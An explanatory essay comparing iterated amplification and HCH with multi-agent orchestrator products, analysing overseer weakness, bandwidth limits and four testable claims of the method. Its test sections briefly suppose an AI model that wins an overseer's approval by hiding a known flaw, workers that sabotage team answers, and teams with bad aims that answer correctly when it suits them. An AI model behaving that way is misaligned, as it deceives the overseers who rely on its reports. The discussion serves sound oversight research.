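# What teams of strong AI model copies can and cannot show about amplification with weak overseers

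## What are amplification trees and orchestrators with subagents?

Iterated amplification, which researchers at OpenAI described in 2018, is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that no single person could answer or check. A person with limited time splits a hard question into easier ones, passes these to copies of the system under training and combines their answers. The system then learns from the combined answer, and the cycle repeats. The ideal limit of the method is an endless tree of people who consult copies of themselves, known as HCH. Since 2025, AI companies have sold products with a similar structure, in which one instance of a strong language model divides a task among other instances and merges their reports. Whether the record of these products is evidence about amplification depends on the details of both designs.

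A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. Tokens are chunks of text, and companies use them to measure and price requests and responses, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). The context window is the amount of text a model can process at once. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context window. Instances of the same model share everything the model learned in training and differ only in the text they are given and some randomness in their output. A company can start a thousand instances for the price of the tokens. People can't be copied this way, so the human version began as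 a thought experiment.

### The tree of people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted the definition of HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", on 29 January 2016. The post, now on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), describes an imaginary man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

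Readers of the post asked how this process ever ends. If Hugh always passes his question on, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. One commenter, Vaniver, gave a rule that does terminate, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits only what is too complicated. For example, he might see that he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C. He sends each lemma to a copy, and the copy working on A may want three smaller lemmas in turn. The copies then send their answers back up the tree. Since messages travel only up and down the tree, a thousand Hughs in different branches may end up proving the same lemma. As paulfchristiano conceded, if the questions do not get smaller on the way down, the definition allows a class of possible answers instead of just one, and some of them may be bad.

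Another commenter, Rafael Harth, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes whose two settings are which human is used and how much time each copy gets. Hugh's time doesn't run down while his copies work. The time setting matters a good deal. If each person has one day and can ask ten questions, a tree with ten levels uses about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed that such a tree could go roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers may pass along pointers to material. cousin_it, the commenter who had asked, objected that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

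Their disagreement is about factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small tasks for workers who each see only their own part. The name comes from the research organisation Ought, whose *Factored Cognition* contains the plainest version of the thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer, and you may delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who are as capable and motivated as you are. Each copy gets 15 minutes by its own clock, but you receive the answers immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. In a second step, each copy gets 100 assistants too. Up to 10,101 people, including you, can then contribute about 2,500 hours of thought to one answer, while you still spend only 15 minutes.

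### One round of iterated amplification

No machine imitates Hugh perfectly, and nobody can run an infinite tree. paulfchristiano therefore listed variants that people could build, including one in which a prediction algorithm guesses what a human would say after consulting that same algorithm. This system cannot be more capable than the predictor inside it. In the 2018 proposal, the helper improves during training.

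In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write H for a human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for H and several copies of X working together on one question. H is the overseer, meaning whoever splits the question, combines the answers and thereby defines what counts as a good answer.

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion Q₁ that would help with it.
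2. A copy of X answers with A₁. H reads the answer and writes Q₂, which may depend on A₁, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), learning to produce A from Q alone.

To save human time, the 2018 design adds a second model, H′, which learns from transcripts of these sessions how H splits questions and combines answers. H′ then takes over the overseer's role and generates most of the training pairs. All of these steps run in parallel, so describing them as "rounds" is a simplification.

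Step 4 is distillation, which trains a single model to reproduce the composite's output without its tree of calls. The other half of the cycle is *amplification*, the gain from letting H and the copies work together. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) describes the trade-off in terms of the system's ability, L. Amplification raises it to L + a but uses more computation. Distillation lowers it to L + a − d, because the student is a little worse than the team it imitates, but the student needs much less computation to run. A cycle increases the system's ability only if a is greater than d.

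The first copies of X are nearly useless. X answers at random, H gets nonsense back, and the composite is in effect H alone. But H can handle some easy questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. Now H has helpers for easy questions and can manage slightly harder ones by breaking them into easy pieces, which X learns next. According to Christiano and colleagues, the composite stays modestly ahead of X at each point, and X chases it. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The tree itself disappears after training, and the model may reach its answers by some quite different route. (The 2018 experiments covered five artificial problems, with a hand-coded algorithm in H's place.)

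No one consults an answer key at any point in this process. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to choose between two designs for a public transit system. H might ask copies of X to compare the designs' costs and usefulness and to look for risks. H then judges how much delay is worth how much money. X learns that judgement along with the skill, because the judgement is recorded only in how H combines their answers.

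### One run of an orchestrator

An orchestrator is a model instance that splits a task, hands the parts to other instances, called subagents, and combines what they return. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window". Handing out several parts at once is called fan-out, and it is usually one level deep.

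The best-documented early case is Claude's Research feature, which answers users' questions by searching the web and other sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a run from start to finish. A lead agent receives the query, thinks through an approach and saves its plan to external memory, because the system cuts off the contents of its context window beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits on its task. The subagents search independently, judge what they find, adjust their next query and report their findings. The lead waits for the whole batch to finish and cannot steer a subagent midway, and the subagents cannot coordinate with one another. The lead then synthesises the reports and sends out another batch if it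 decides it needs more research. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims to their sources, and the user gets a report with citations.

In the version Anthropic tested, the lead ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model from the same family, so the subagents were not copies of the lead.

Orchestrators of late 2026 often come closer to using literal copies of a model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a user-defined subagent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. According to Anthropic's documentation, it begins with a fresh context window, works from a written task message and returns a summary. It can start its own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, and by default 20 can run at once. For OpenAI's coding agent Codex, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed limits of six open threads and a single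 layer in mid-2026, and warned that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of starting many subagents. By September, OpenAI also offered a setting called Ultra, under which ChatGPT delegates suitable work without an explicit request.

Larger teams need a different arrangement because a thousand reports would overwhelm the lead's context window. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that holds the plan and intermediate results, so only the final answer reaches Claude's context. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session, with some trying to refute others' findings before the results are included. In November 2026, Mediasat reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a prototype operating system that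 boots on a laptop. CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs* (2026) also describes the run, as part of Anthropic's own testing.

### One task in both designs

One of Anthropic's examples fits both designs well. The task is to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. Suppose there are 70 such companies with ten directors each.

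Suppose Hugh gets the task first, on Ought's terms. At two minutes a company, he could cover only seven boards in his 15 minutes. So he asks one copy of himself for the list of companies, then asks each of 70 more copies who sits on one company's board today. Before sending the question, he has to decide whether a director who has announced a departure but not yet left still counts. He must include that decision in the question, because the copies cannot see his reasoning. Most of them check the company's website and its latest filing, copy out ten names and finish early. One finds that the two sources disagree and asks a copy of its own to search the news for a resignation. Hugh then pastes the 70 short lists together. He has 29 delegations left and can use a few to check for gaps.

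With subagents, the lead agent finds the list of companies, writes a plan and divides the work. Anthropic does not give the split it used, but ten subagents with seven companies each would work. Each subagent runs its searches in its own context window, keeps the long pages it reads there, and returns only the names to the lead agent. If a report leaves out two companies, the lead agent starts another subagent for those two. Anthropic reports that its multi-agent system found the correct answers, whereas a single agent, searching one thing after another, failed. The multi-agent system also used far more tokens.

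So far the runs are hard to tell apart. In both, looking up one board is a leaf task, which a worker answers without splitting it further, and any worker could do any leaf. A lone worker runs out of time or of room in its context window. A badly written question also leads to poor work in either design. When Anthropic's lead agent sent out an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the automotive chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

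The runs differ once the list is finished. In iterated amplification, the question and the list become a training example, and the next X is trained to answer without 70 helpers. Anthropic's account of Research includes no such step. The user receives the report, and the same model handles the next query.

### The formal relation

Write H(Q; F) for the answer that H gives to question Q when H may put questions to F. The human designs then take one line each:

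- Amplify^H(X)(Q) = H(Q; X)
- HCH(Q) = H(Q; HCH)

Amplification thus leaves HCH unchanged: Amplify^H(HCH) = HCH. Iterated amplification works towards HCH by training each new model X₍ₙ₊₁₎ to approximate Amplify^H(Xₙ). If every imitation were perfect and X₀ useless, X₁ would answer like Hugh alone, X₂ like Hugh with helpers who work alone, and Xₙ like a tree of Hughs n levels deep.

For an orchestrator, put a model M in every place where HCH has a human:

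- Amplify^M(M)(Q) = M(Q; M)

An orchestrator with subagents is a single amplification step, without distillation, in which the model M is its own overseer. Claude Code permits three layers, which gives Amplify^M(Amplify^M(Amplify^M(M))), with no learning between layers. The formula stays the same if the orchestrator starts more subagents after reading the first answers, because the overseer H can also read one answer before asking the next question.

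Both designs use copies in nearly the same sense, so copying doesn't distinguish them. A copy of Hugh has Hugh's abilities and habits but starts from the question it receives, much as a subagent starts with a fresh context window. Claude Code also offers a "fork", which inherits the whole conversation so far. A fork duplicates the orchestrator more exactly but fits factored cognition less well, because the worker receives far more than its own part of the problem.

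The formula is an idealisation, and products depart from it in both places where M appears. The version of Research that Anthropic tested was Amplify^M(N), with Opus 4 as M and Sonnet 4 as N. In a dynamic workflow, a script that M wrote does much of the coordinating, much as the hand-coded overseer did in the 2018 experiments.

Teams of this kind can also be trained without distillation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offers a system in which one orchestrator directs up to 300 subagents, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm*. The company uses reinforcement learning on this team, but only the orchestrator learns. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the subagents to players. In iterated amplification, by contrast, the model in the subagent role, X, learns to do alone what the whole team did.

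## In what sense are the overseers weak and the model copies strong?

The formula Amplify^M(M) uses one model as both the overseer and the learner. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 proposal kept these roles separate, and its title called the human overseer a weak expert and the model in training a strong learner. "Weak" can mean at least five things here, and a person in the tree differs from a subagent on nearly all of them.

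| Meaning of "weak" | Person in the tree | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Little time | Has 15 minutes to a day | Has no clock, only a limit on tokens |
| Little context | Sees a question and small parts of the material | Starts afresh, with room for a long novel |
| Little knowledge | Knows what Hugh knew that morning | Knows what its model learned in training |
| Low bandwidth | In the strict version, takes in fewer than 100 bits at a step | Can take in millions of bits |
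| Less ability than the supervised model | Falls behind the model late in training | Has an orchestrator as able as itself, or more so |

### A billion people with one day each

According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano limited each person to a day because the training method, supervised learning, needs many labelled examples, and nobody could collect enough if each one took a month. Yudkowsky is an AI researcher and one of the proposal's most persistent critics.

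The ten-level tree from the comments on paulfchristiano's post shows how much work such short lives can add up to. There is one person at the top, ten on the next level and a billion at the bottom:

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 people

If each person works for one day, the total is about 3 million person-years, the same as 100,000 researchers working for 30 years. Nine out of ten of these people are at the bottom, where they have one day to think and can't ask anyone else.

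Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, but said that this depended on which human was in the tree, that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it thought a day was too short even for calculus and asked for a description of a typical day at each level, which nobody in the thread supplied.

Yudkowsky pressed the same doubt with a harder case. He asked how copies that start out knowing only concrete arithmetic, and are smart enough to reach algebra by evening, would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. A teacher can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. The only way he could see was for the copies to carry out the steps of some smarter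 program without understanding it, like "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". (A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer.) As he understood it, a realistic version would also start with agents less intelligent than the average human, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 and a day each would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can split cognitive work, and that experiments should settle it. He thought such teams could do things he considered harder than Hessian-free optimization. He agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long, but expected even short-lived humans to eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. Their main disagreement is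 therefore whether a group can hold an understanding that takes months to build if each member has only a day.

A reasonable argument for Christiano's view is that calculus can be written as formal rules, which a group can divide so that each member handles one. But this probably works better for checking a derivation than for finding one, since a person choosing the next idea may need the whole theory in mind at once. Someone with only a day could easily spend all of it reading what earlier copies wrote.

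Subagents don't have this problem. They start every task with calculus and general relativity already learned, so if they derived Einstein's equations, that would be no evidence that people who learn for a day at a time could do so. A subagent's closest equivalent to a time limit is its token limit. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word and a person reads 250 words a minute, a 200,000-token window holds ten hours of reading, or forty of Ought's 15-minute slots. Today's trees are also far smaller. With ten subagents per instance, the three layers that Claude Code allows would contain 1,111 instances including the main conversation, about a millionth of the number in cousin_it's tree.

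### Little context and little knowledge

A subagent resembles the person in the tree more closely in its access to context. Christiano and colleagues imagined asking for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document that the overseer H never reads in full. H looks at small parts as needed and splits the question until each piece depends on isolated facts. In their experiments, however, only the overseer had this limited view. The model X processed the whole context first and reused that work for every subquestion, which made training about ten times faster. HCH and Ought's version of factored cognition limit how much context every worker sees.

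A hundred pages of 500 words come to roughly 67,000 tokens, a third of a 200,000-token window, so one subagent could read the whole document. Splitting is necessary only with more material. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems are good at handling information that exceeds a single context window, but are a poor fit for work in which all agents must share the same context. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, the company describes search as compression, in which subagents explore different aspects of a question and condense the most important tokens for the lead agent. The lead agent is then in much the same position as H, because it has to judge summaries of pages it has not read.

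Lack of knowledge is different, because copies share the same gaps. If Hugh has never learned French, a billion Hughs can't speak it either, though some of them could use a dictionary. Yudkowsky's example of workers who know only arithmetic shows how ignorance would make the problem harder. A subagent running on a current model has learned far more than any one person could, and it usually has search tools.

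### Weak relative to the task or to the model

OpenAI's announcement of the method, by Christiano and Amodei, describes its targets as tasks that humans cannot perform or judge directly. The 2018 paper's examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network, where one person cannot take in all the observations. Here the person is weak relative to the task, however good the model is. At the start of training, the person is much stronger than X but still cannot set economic policy alone.

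An overseer can also be weak relative to the model and equal to the task. A novice at chess can confirm that a grandmaster's move is checkmate. But the 2018 title makes sense only if the expert is weaker than the learner, and one of the experiments shows how this comes about. The question is where an item ends up if someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items k times, for k up to 63. The hand-coded H knows one trick, which is that 2k shuffles are k shuffles followed by k more:

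σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

H can look up the result of a single shuffle, so without help it can work out two or three repetitions. Once X has learned those, H can ask X for them and work out four to seven, which X then learns. After a few more doublings, X can answer directly for 63 repetitions, far more than H can work out in its one step. Training took about 7,000 calls to H in total. H and the copies together always remained slightly more accurate than X, so they could keep teaching X long after it had become much better than H alone. But H was weak here because its steps were limited. With enough steps, H could have used the same method to reach 63 repetitions without any model.

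*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures the gap between overseer and model in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91%. In the paper's numerical examples, oversight through a chain of levels succeeds less than 52% of the time when the supervised system is 400 points stronger than the baseline overseer, and less often as the gap widens.

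When an orchestrator and its subagents run on the same model, there is no such gap in capability, and in the version of Research that Anthropic tested, the orchestrator was the stronger model. A subagent is also usually capable enough for its task. For example, a subagent that has to find the directors of seven companies can do so by itself. The orchestrator may well be unable to finish the whole list in one context window, but a larger window would fix that because the orchestrator lacks room, not ability.

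### High and low bandwidth

Two versions of iterated amplification differ in bandwidth, which is how much information an overseer may take in at one step. A high-bandwidth overseer, such as Hugh, is a person who has 15 minutes to a day and may read whatever the time allows, including the full answers to subquestions. A low-bandwidth overseer may respond only to inputs from a fixed and fairly small set, and has to pass on anything larger unread. This restriction is for security, because some message might turn a helpful overseer against its task, and researchers can search a small set of messages for such attacks.

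In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano estimated how large a set of queries people could search for attacks. Someone who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He suspected that applying a little selection pressure, instead of sampling at random, would let them find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million random queries feasible. He felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ queries, felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and was unsure where in between attacks would begin.

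A choice among n equally likely inputs carries log₂ n bits, which is about 27 bits for 10⁸ inputs and 100 bits for 10³⁰. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two words use up the 27 bits and seven use up nearly all of the 100.

Hard questions can pass through such a narrow opening only if nobody has to read them whole. Suppose the question is whether some event caused the Great Depression. The overseer sees a placeholder, [a], and asks "when did [a] happen?" Someone who wanted to know whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu would ask the same thing, so the subquestion gives away little about the question behind it. Christiano turned this into a condition. Let µ(Q) be the probability that a person asked to pick a question at random picks Q, and define the complexity of Q as −log µ(Q). Suppose that half the time the person picks a random question and then takes one of its N subquestions.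 For a subquestion Q′ that could have come from any of the questions Qᵢ,

µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Q′ is therefore simpler than its parent as long as the parent makes up no more than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵, so each subquestion has to drop about 5 bits of information about its parent. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected to find a better one.

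The restriction limits what the overseer knows. A person who knows French can translate a sentence but may be unable to explain how, and can't use that skill when nobody is allowed to see the entire sentence. Christiano wrote that after enough rounds, the system may not know French at all and may have only advice such as "consult a dictionary". He called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

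A lookup table could replace such an overseer. Someone could give Hugh every input in the set once, record his responses, and use the list from then on. At 30 seconds an entry, 10⁸ entries would take about 830,000 hours, or some 400 working years. A list of 10³⁰ entries is possible only in principle, but the argument is the same. A tree of lookup tables can do whatever a tree of low-bandwidth Hughs can do, so anyone who doubts that lookup tables could discover general relativity should also doubt that the low-bandwidth Hughs could.

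Christiano embraced this conclusion. He argued that if enough impoverished overseers together can become arbitrarily smart, then the table is a simple "core" for reasoning, and finding it is an important research problem. A computer's processor also follows a short list of rules, so a short list is not an obstacle in itself. But a processor needs a program, and in the tree the program has to come from Hugh's answers to tiny questions. Christiano thought finding a small core would require a better understanding of intelligence.

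Orchestrators are far outside this regime. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries up to 16.6 bits, so a 200,000-token window can hold about 3.3 million bits, or one of about 10 to the power of 1,000,000 possible inputs. An overseer limited to 10³⁰ possible inputs, about 100 bits, could read only six tokens. Real text is much more predictable than random tokens, so 3.3 million bits is an upper limit. But even at one bit per token, the window would hold 2,000 times the amount that Christiano considered pretty unsafe.

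Product design also favours more bandwidth. The semiconductor instruction that misled Anthropic's subagents was only four words long, which is at most 53 bits with a 10,000-word vocabulary. Anthropic's remedy was to tell each subagent more. A researcher could limit a model's messages to 27 bits, and some experiments do restrict what workers see, but Claude Code's subagents receive a free-form task message and return a free-form summary.

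An orchestrator can therefore resemble only high-bandwidth amplification, and only a variant in which the overseer is about as able as its helpers. A high-bandwidth overseer can do anything a low-bandwidth one can, by ignoring most of what it receives. So if no possible high-bandwidth team of some worker can do a task, no low-bandwidth team of that worker can either. But a high-bandwidth team's success doesn't show that the low-bandwidth design, the one Christiano hoped to make secure, would also succeed.

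## What does amplification claim, and what would test each claim?

A team's success can support one part of the case for amplification and leave the rest untested. Christiano has described his hope for the method as three conditions. The first is that amplification preserves alignment, meaning that if the members try to do what the user wants, so does the team. The second is that distillation also preserves alignment, provided the team is smart enough relative to the model it trains. The third is that amplification makes the team smart enough. This third condition combines two claims, because a team can be slightly better than its members without ever reaching the hardest tasks. Separating them gives four claims in total.

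The *gain claim* is that several coordinated copies of an agent answer better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues call this the "key assumption" of their method. If q(S) is the quality of a system's answers, then

q(Amplify^H(X)) > q(X)

This has to hold for every version of X during training, because X cannot improve by learning from a composite that is no better than X itself.

The *decomposition claim* is that people can split tasks far beyond any one worker until every part is within a worker's reach. The parts include the splitting and the combining, which some worker also has to do. In 2016 Christiano gave a name to the way this could fail. An obstruction divides all possible agents into a weaker and a stronger group, such that amplifying a member of the weaker group never produces anything as good as a member of the stronger group. A team can keep improving and still never cross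 that line. Suppose the first round of amplification adds one unit of ability and each later round adds half as much as the one before:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

The gain claim is true in every round, but a task that needs three units stays out of reach forever.

The *preservation claim* is that a team stays as reliable and well-intentioned as its workers while it grows. Christiano calls the intentions he wants "corrigible". In a conversation, a corrigible agent is honest, volunteers useful information and follows instructions. If a worker behaves badly with probability ε, the team should behave badly with probability no higher than ε, because small increases compound. A failure rate that starts at one in a million and doubles each round reaches about one in a thousand after ten rounds and is close to certainty after twenty.

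The *supervision claim* is that the composite can train and judge a model stronger than the unaided overseer, with no external grader. Christiano and Amodei call this "indirect supervision". According to Christiano and colleagues, their method differs from AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, mainly in having no external objective. AlphaZero also amplifies and distils, by searching possible moves and then training on the results. But the rules of the game determine who won, so AlphaZero never depends on an overseer's opinion.

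### How each claim can fail alone

Christiano treats all of this as conjecture. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and listed obstacles that might defeat it, though none that would count against the gain claim. Some important parts of thinking may be both too big to learn safely from a human and impossible to split safely, which would make the decomposition claim false. Amplification may magnify certain errors or fail to preserve corrigibility, which would make the preservation claim false. Overseers may be unable to tell what a model is doing "even if amplification works quite well", in which case supervision would fail.

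None of the four claims logically implies another. In each of four imagined cases, a different claim is false while the other three are true.

- **Gain fails.** A strong model X proves theorems. Good lemmas exist for the next theorem, but Hugh picks bad ones, and his team proves no more than X does alone. The team can still check X's proofs line by line and reward the sound ones, so X keeps improving.
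- **Decomposition fails.** In a variant of an example by Christiano, Hugh's brain holds a random function that turns any string of bits into 0 or 1. Nobody can find the value without reading him the string, at one bit per second. Hugh has one day, so no number of Hughs can handle a string longer than 86,400 bits. With shorter strings, a team can honestly answer questions about thousands of them at once and train a model on the answers.
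- **Preservation fails.** Ten workers contribute to each answer, and each has a 1% chance of sabotaging it. If one saboteur is enough, the team spoils 1 − 0.99¹⁰ of its answers, or 9.6%. It may still solve much harder problems than one worker can, and a model can still learn from scores that are right nine times in ten.
- **Supervision fails.** A team designs good transit systems and reports honestly on them. It then has to grade designs by a stronger model. The model can predict that a certain tunnel will flood, and its designs score better when they leave this out. Nobody on the team knows enough to ask.

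The 2018 design needs all four claims to be true. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky objected that he saw no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work. This worry is reasonable because limiting bandwidth to short messages makes preservation more plausible but decomposition less plausible. Even someone who gives each claim an 80% chance and treats them as independent should give all four together only a 41% chance.

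### A test for each claim

| Claim | Supporting observation | Observation against it | Condition for a fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | A team answers better than one copy | A team spends more than one copy and still answers no better | Both sides use the same model and tools, and equal budgets if coordination is to get the credit |
| Decomposition | Workers together solve a task that none of them can solve alone | Teams stop improving at some level, whatever their size and however they split the task | Every worker fails alone, even with many attempts, and nobody who can solve the task writes the split |
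| Preservation | The rate of bad behaviour stays level or falls as the team grows | The rate rises with size, or well-meaning workers form a team with a harmful aim | The experimenter measures one worker and teams of several sizes, including on inputs meant to mislead them |
| Supervision | A model trained only on the composite's judgement gives right answers beyond the unaided overseer's ability | The model wins the composite's approval with wrong answers | The model is stronger than the overseer, and no external grader affects training or oversight |

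The right comparison for testing the gain claim depends on what the result is meant to show. Suppose ten copies with a minute each beat one copy with a minute. The composite can then teach X, and for the 2018 method even a small margin is enough. But one copy with ten minutes might have done just as well, so an equal-budget comparison would settle whether coordination helped. Losing that comparison wouldn't refute the gain claim, because amplification is allowed to be wasteful. In Christiano's simplest example, one copy thinks about the problem and passes a hint to a second copy, so the pair has twice as long to think.

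A test of decomposition needs a task that is too hard for a worker, not just too long. Looking up 70 boards of directors would not qualify, because any worker could look up any board. It also matters who divides the task. Christiano and colleagues used a hand-coded algorithm as their overseer and acknowledged that their experiments gave no evidence on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. If an expert who knows the solution designs the subtasks, success shows that the task can be divided, but not that the workers could have found the division themselves.

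Failures are harder to interpret, since one failed team may have chosen a poor way to split the task. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano asked critics to show that the natural ways of fixing a problem all fail. The best evidence against decomposition would be a plateau in performance that persists across many splits, team sizes and time limits, preferably with an explanation for it.

Successful tests are only weak evidence for the preservation claim. The claim covers every team size and every input, so one clear failure at a given size counts heavily against it, but a run of good behaviour doesn't rule out rare failures. At 95% confidence, 1,000 independent runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, and a team that will answer millions of questions needs a much lower rate. Accuracy alone also can't show whether a team has good aims, because a team with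 bad aims may answer correctly whenever that suits them. The test therefore has to include situations in which a team with bad aims would act differently from one with good aims.

In the supervision test, the experimenter needs to know whether the model's answers are right, but the claim is about tasks for which nobody has an answer key. Christiano and colleagues chose problems with computable answers so that they could measure success easily, and said that in the long run they cared about tasks without such answers. An experimenter can hide the key and use it only to score the finished model. The key must not influence the training, the overseer or the choice of which version to report. Even then, applying the result to tasks with no key is an extrapolation.

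Training has to cover the subquestions the overseer will ask as well as the questions people care about. Otherwise, a failure may only show that X never learned to be a useful helper.

### Three readings of HCH

People who ask whether HCH "works" may be asking different things. *Epistemology of HCH* separates three readings, and the four claims fall under more than one of them.

HCH can be read as an ideal of considered judgement, a definition of what a person would conclude under ideal conditions. In an earlier version, Christiano gave the person a few days, all their normal tools and an oracle that works like Hugh's machine, and called the resulting answer the person's considered judgement. The test of this definition is whether it fits our intuitions about good judgement, such as the intuition that an answer should address the question. Joe Collman's argument about debate, a related training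 method, suggests that HCH might not do this. An altruistic Hugh who gets a trivial question might reply with a cure for a cancer, because that would do more good. The preservation claim about intentions belongs to this reading, since it concerns whether Hugh would endorse what the tree does.

HCH can also be read as a scheme that might be aligned if someone built it. This reading assumes that people want HCH and asks how closely they can approximate it and what that would require. The gain and supervision claims belong here, along with the reliability part of the preservation claim and the practical part of the decomposition claim. People can only approximate HCH because, as a commenter on paulfchristiano's post pointed out, the complete version needs infinitely many training processes if each level of the tree needs its own. *Epistemology of HCH* places Ought's experiments on factored cognition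 under this reading and cautions against judging them by what they show about HCH's alignment.

The remaining reading treats HCH as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. Hugh is a black box with certain abilities, and the question is which problems a tree of such boxes can solve and with what resources. This is decomposition in principle. It is much easier to establish than decomposition in practice, which also requires Hugh to come up with the right program. Preservation is hard even to state here, because nobody has formally defined a "cooperative" or "reasonable" human.

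### What amplification does not promise

According to a summary by the alignment researcher William Saunders, Christiano's amplification approach aims to build an agent only about as capable as one that some known, unaligned machine learning method would produce. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano described the long-term goal as finding, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned version that works nearly as well. At the time, he was targeting two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and was not trying to compete with other kinds of AI.

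Decomposition therefore only has to match what ordinary training would achieve with the same data and computing power. Amplification doesn't need to discover new physics unless ordinary training would produce a model that does. If it would, a team that gets stuck at calculus is a failure, however safe it is.

Amplification also doesn't promise to prevent all mistakes. Christiano has said that the method is meant to prevent intentional catastrophic actions, and that an aligned AI could still contribute to a catastrophe by mistake. For example, a robot that clumsily knocks down a wall it was supposed to paint is incompetent but may still be aligned. A robot that paints the wall perfectly and also plants a bomb is not aligned. A test of preservation that counts only errors would classify the first robot as misaligned and the second as aligned.

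A good training signal also doesn't guarantee a good model. A commenter on Saunders's summary was optimistic about amplification largely because it seemed a good step forward on defining good behaviour in a form that a model could learn. Making sure that training produces that behaviour is a separate problem, because a model might learn an aim that matches the team's answers in training but leads to different behaviour afterwards. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) therefore assesses outer alignment, whether the training objective is the right one, separately from inner alignment, whether the model adopts it. Success on the supervision test would not rule out a failure of inner alignment in situations unlike those in the test.

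Christiano has written that amplification in the general sense doesn't require a human, and that the process might start from a simple core of reasoning rules. An orchestrator can therefore be a fair test of the gain claim, even though a model does all the splitting and combining.

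## Do several copies of a model outperform one copy?

Teams of model instances have often beaten a single agent when they could spend more tokens. When both have the same budget, the single agent often does as well or better, although teams keep a large advantage on some tasks that divide into independent parts. The gain claim, that several coordinated copies answer better than one, requires only that teams win when they can spend more. The best-known figures don't establish whether those wins come from coordination or from the extra tokens.

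### Anthropic's figures from 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that its multi-agent system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation of research tasks. This is presumably a relative improvement, so the score could have risen from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

The team and the lone agent differed in model and token use as well as in the number of agents. The subagents ran on a weaker model, Sonnet 4, which if anything handicapped the team. But the team's token use gave it an advantage. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. If those averages also hold for the evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the lone agent.

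Anthropic also analysed BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The 80% figure doesn't show that extra tokens produced 80% of the 90.2% gain, because the two figures come from different tests and explained variance only measures how closely scores and token counts move together. For instance, an agent that gives up early uses few tokens and fails, but both may result from whatever made it give up.

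Still, Anthropic itself says that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". It also found that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

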